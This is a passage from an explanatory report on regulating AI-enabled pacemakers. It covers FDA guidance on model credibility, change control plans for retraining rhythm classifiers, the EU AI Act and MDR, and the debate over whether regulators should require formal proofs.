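The team then used UPPAAL to prove some of the document's high-level properties, along with other critical properties drawn from conversations with Brian Larson of Boston Scientific. No paragraph in the document justifies the properties from those conversations, so the assurance case has to record why they matter. The team also planned to extend the case to the generated code. Its circuit board later met the time limits only to within 4 ms, so an accurate claim about the board would have to include that tolerance.

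After many infusion pump recalls, the FDA recommended in 2014 that pump makers submit assurance cases. That recommendation doesn't cover pacemakers.

People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, which can make them miss hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because people assumed an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway. A reviewer of a pacemaker's assurance case should therefore look for missing hazards, for example by asking whether the heart model can produce endless loop tachycardia.

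### When a simulated patient counts as evidence

In 2023 the FDA published guidance on the credibility of computational models that companies use as evidence. Under this guidance, a company first states the question it wants to answer and exactly how the model will help answer it. The company then rates the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk calls for stronger evidence that the model is credible.

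Suppose a company uses a heart model to prove that its algorithm stops endless loops. A wrong answer could leave a patient with a racing heart for hours. The model's influence is high if the proof is the only evidence, but lower if the company has also tested the algorithm in patients whose hearts conduct backwards, in which case the FDA could accept weaker evidence for the model.

The guidance lists eight kinds of credibility evidence, including comparisons with measurements from patients. Another kind is emergent behaviour, where the model reproduces a known effect that its builders did not program directly. The repaired heart model of 2012 shows this, because Jiang and colleagues added only conduction between the chambers and the endless loop followed from it.

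Models that resemble typical hearts do better when compared with measurements, and the random heart resembles no patient. A company that submitted a proof based on it would have to explain to reviewers why a poor match with patients is harmless in the proof but would be a serious flaw in a simulation that predicts average outcomes.

The credibility guidance covers models based on physics or physiology, but not models learned from data. A company that trained a neural network on recordings to imitate the heart would have to justify the network some other way.

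Separate FDA guidance, also from 2023, covers physiologic closed-loop control, in which a device measures something in the body and adjusts treatment automatically. The vancomycin device would be a clear example. The FDA recommends that companies consider what happens when a sensor fails, give the device a suitable fallback mode, and show that any simulated patients used in testing are credible. The FDA's draft guidance on AI refers companies to this guidance for relevant devices, so a dosing network could fall under both.

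### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The January 2025 draft is the FDA document that would apply most directly to a pacemaker with a neural network, because it covers PMA applications and deals mainly with machine learning. It makes recommendations about the data, the model's design and training, performance tests, and monitoring after the device goes on sale. It also advises companies to collect evidence on whether the device benefits people of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages similarly.

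This evidence comes mostly from measurement, which suits a network that recognises heart rhythms. For a network that uses timer readings to decide when to pace, a company could also submit stronger evidence than test results, such as a proof that the network follows the lower rate rule.

According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), two industry associations, AdvaMed and MDMA, objected that the draft takes a one-size-fits-all approach that focuses on complex devices and does not address simpler ones. The complaint seems fair for implants, because a fixed network with fewer than 3,000 weights raises fewer questions than a large model that a supplier updates every few months.

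The guidance has no legal force even when final, because "should" in FDA guidance means "recommended." FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version on the B-list, which is for guidances the agency publishes only as resources permit. It did not appear that year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency made the final version one of its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

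### A plan for retraining a rhythm classifier

Makers of heart implants often change their devices. According to Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, the FDA approved 77 original premarket approval (PMA) applications for these implants between 1979 and 2012, and 5,829 supplements, which are applications to change an approved device. A company that retrained a device's neural network every few months would file many more supplements.

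A predetermined change control plan avoids most of that paperwork. The company describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA approves the plan, can make them without a new submission for each. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress authorised them, according to a law firm's analysis, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance issued that August, applies to AI-enabled devices, including those that need a PMA. A plan has three parts.

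Suppose an implant contains a small network that labels each five-second stretch of signal as dangerous or harmless, and the company wants to retrain it every year on recordings from patients. The plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | new weights only; same layers, same bipolar signal, same medical use |
| Method for making and testing them | test on 300 new patients, with one dangerous rhythm from each; install the network only if it misses none and raises no more false alarms than the old one |
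| Assessment of their impact | which patients might do worse; what happens if an update fails halfway; how to restore the old weights |

If the network misses none of the 300 rhythms, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such rhythms. But this is true only if the company tests a single network. A network that misses exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company trains 20 such networks and tests each on a different group of patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. If the company reused the same 300 patients, it would gradually select networks that suit those patients. The plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts and specify where new test patients will come from.

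A proof does not have this problem. If the plan requires a verifier to prove a property before each update, a network that passes has that property no matter how many failed before it, assuming the verifier has no bugs. This is a good reason to include proofs in change plans, since the FDA does not review each new network and has to rely on the criteria it approved in advance.

How much of the earlier evidence survives depends on the kind of retraining:

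| Evidence | New weights | New layer sizes | Unipolar signals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits of the hand-written timers, proved with the random heart | still valid | still valid | still valid |
| Proof of the runtime enforcer | still valid | still valid | still valid |
| Limit on the network's running time | still valid | repeat | still valid |
| Robustness proofs around recorded beats | repeat | repeat | repeat, with unipolar recordings |
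| Accuracy on patients' recordings | repeat | repeat | repeat, with unipolar recordings |
| Does the plan cover the change? | yes | no | no |

The proofs about the timers and the enforcer still hold after the network is retrained, because they cover every sequence of beats, including any that the network outputs by mistake.

Changing even one weight voids the robustness proofs, but a verifier can repeat them automatically. To protect patients whom the old network served well, the plan could also require a proof, of the kind Baninajjar and colleagues developed, that the new network is right whenever the old one is.

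Retraining can also invalidate a proof indirectly. Suppose engineers proved that the device always recognises a fast atrium if the sensing network never misses two beats in a row, an assumption they based on tests of the old network. The theorem still holds after retraining, but its assumption may be false. Malhotra and colleagues recommend keeping a register of assumptions and repeating only the proofs that a change invalidates. This could save a lot of work with ordinary code, where a change often affects one function. But retraining a network affects every proof about it, so this approach saves work only on proofs about the surrounding components.

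### What the generative AI paper indicates

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on programs that generate text, images or other content. A rhythm classifier is not such a program, and MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not communicate its expectations for evidence. The paper is still useful because it shows the agency considering devices whose behaviour nobody can fully specify.

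The FDA proposes to judge risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity, from giving information to acting without supervision. A network that decides when to pace would rank at the top of both scales. An alert filter would rank lower, although it also acts by itself when it hides an alert.

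Testing would begin with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, and then move closer to clinical use. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software runs on real patients' data without affecting their care. This would work well for a network that only labels rhythms, but for a network that paces, shadow deployment is open-loop testing, so it could miss endless loop tachycardia and other faults that the device's own pulses help cause.

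The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency suggested a similar exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. That reluctance seems wise for a pacing network, since Medtronic knew of only four pauses in its recalled pacemakers although its own estimate implied far more. Monitoring works better for an alert filter, because clinic staff can review a random sample of the alerts it hides.

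Lenz's more fundamental criticism is that the paper does not discuss how companies should write the requirements from which they derive their pass marks. Researchers face the same problem when they try to specify a rhythm classifier, and Lenz suggests that the FDA should address it before discussing risk and test methods.

The agency had received more than 500 comments with competing advice by the time RAPS's *GenAI* appeared. According to Taylor, the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027.

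### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) also puts pacemakers in its highest risk class. National governments authorise organisations called notified bodies to assess devices. One of these, rather than a central agency, examines the pacemaker's design and clinical evidence. The MDR requires companies to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management, verification and validation, but like the FDA, it doesn't require formal proof.

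The AI Act adds a second set of requirements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. A pacemaker with a pacing network would clearly qualify, so its manufacturer would have to meet requirements including those on data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act doesn't define robustness as a mathematical property, so a proof of local robustness could serve as evidence but wouldn't be enough on its own to show compliance. Human oversight is also hard to apply to a pacemaker, which makes each decision in less than a second. In practice, it would probably mean that a doctor can review the device's decisions later and turn the network off.

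These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027.

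The industry association MedTech Europe had hoped for more than a delay and wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through the MDR alone. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it complains that industrial AI got an exemption and medical devices did not. The European Commission can switch off AI Act requirements that duplicate the MDR, but until it does, companies must follow both, according to Taylor Wessing. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed revising the MDR to make the device rules the main framework and limit the role of the AI Act.

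Under the European AI Act, a change such as retraining does not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment, if the company planned and documented it for the first assessment. This resembles the American change plan, but the MDR still requires the notified body to approve changes to a Class III device that could affect its safety. The AI Act also exempts systems already on the market when its high-risk rules take effect, until their design changes significantly. A company with such a device would have to decide whether new weights count as a significant change, and might put off a useful retraining to keep the exemption.

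### Should regulators ask for proofs?

In their September 2026 paper, Malhotra and colleagues argue for formal evidence because tests find only the failures somebody thought of, while the dangerous ones in a device that runs for months are those nobody anticipated. With proofs, the company can also list by name any properties that remain unproved at release, whereas testing leaves no record of the cases nobody tried.

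The paper is advocacy, and three of its authors work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification. Two others co-founded Assurea, whose team is listed first among the authors. The paper cites successes in other industries. On Line 14 of the Paris Métro, for example, proof replaced unit testing, and the developers report no faults in the proved software since the line opened in 1998. The developers of a system that advises helicopter crews on landing on ships found that proof caught faults more efficiently than the tests they ran alongside it. Malhotra and colleagues give no comparable results for an approved medical device and don't estimate what their proposal would cost.

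The paper also says that formal verification covers every scenario, "leaving nothing to chance", but later concedes that a proof holds only for the properties somebody wrote down, under the recorded assumptions, and as far as the model matches the code. Endless loop tachycardia and the Accolade pacemakers both show that these limits are real. The paper doesn't discuss neural networks.

The pacemaker research supports their position better. Jiang and colleagues found two faults in a type of mode switch used in commercial pacemakers, and doctors had seen one of the faults in patients. The model had only a handful of automata, so a similar check would not be a great burden for a manufacturer.

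A general requirement would be much more burdensome. Wiggelinkhuizen could not search the complete DA+ firmware even with a short list of heart rates, so a rule requiring a proof for all the software might keep good devices off the market. That delay would harm patients who need a pacemaker. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay access to useful devices. Its comments are about generative AI and warn against errors "in either direction", so they only indirectly support the case against requiring proofs.

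Another objection is that companies would prove whatever is easiest. For a heartbeat classifier, that would probably be local robustness, which Baninajjar and colleagues proved around many beats for networks that mislabelled about 8% of beats. Reviewers might give such a result too much weight because it is a theorem. Requiring proofs about pacing rules would also not have addressed the battery problems in the Accolade pacemakers, and could take engineers away from hardware work.

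These objections apply mostly to requiring proofs for everything. The case for requiring them is much stronger for specifications about events and clocks, such as the rate limits, the conditions for entering a fallback mode or the rules of an enforcer. A cardiologist can read these specifications, and the tools to check them have existed for years. For a network that recognises rhythms, tests on many different patients are more informative than any proof now available. If the FDA did ask for proofs, its reviewers should spend most of their time on the formula and the heart model, because a computer can recheck the proof.
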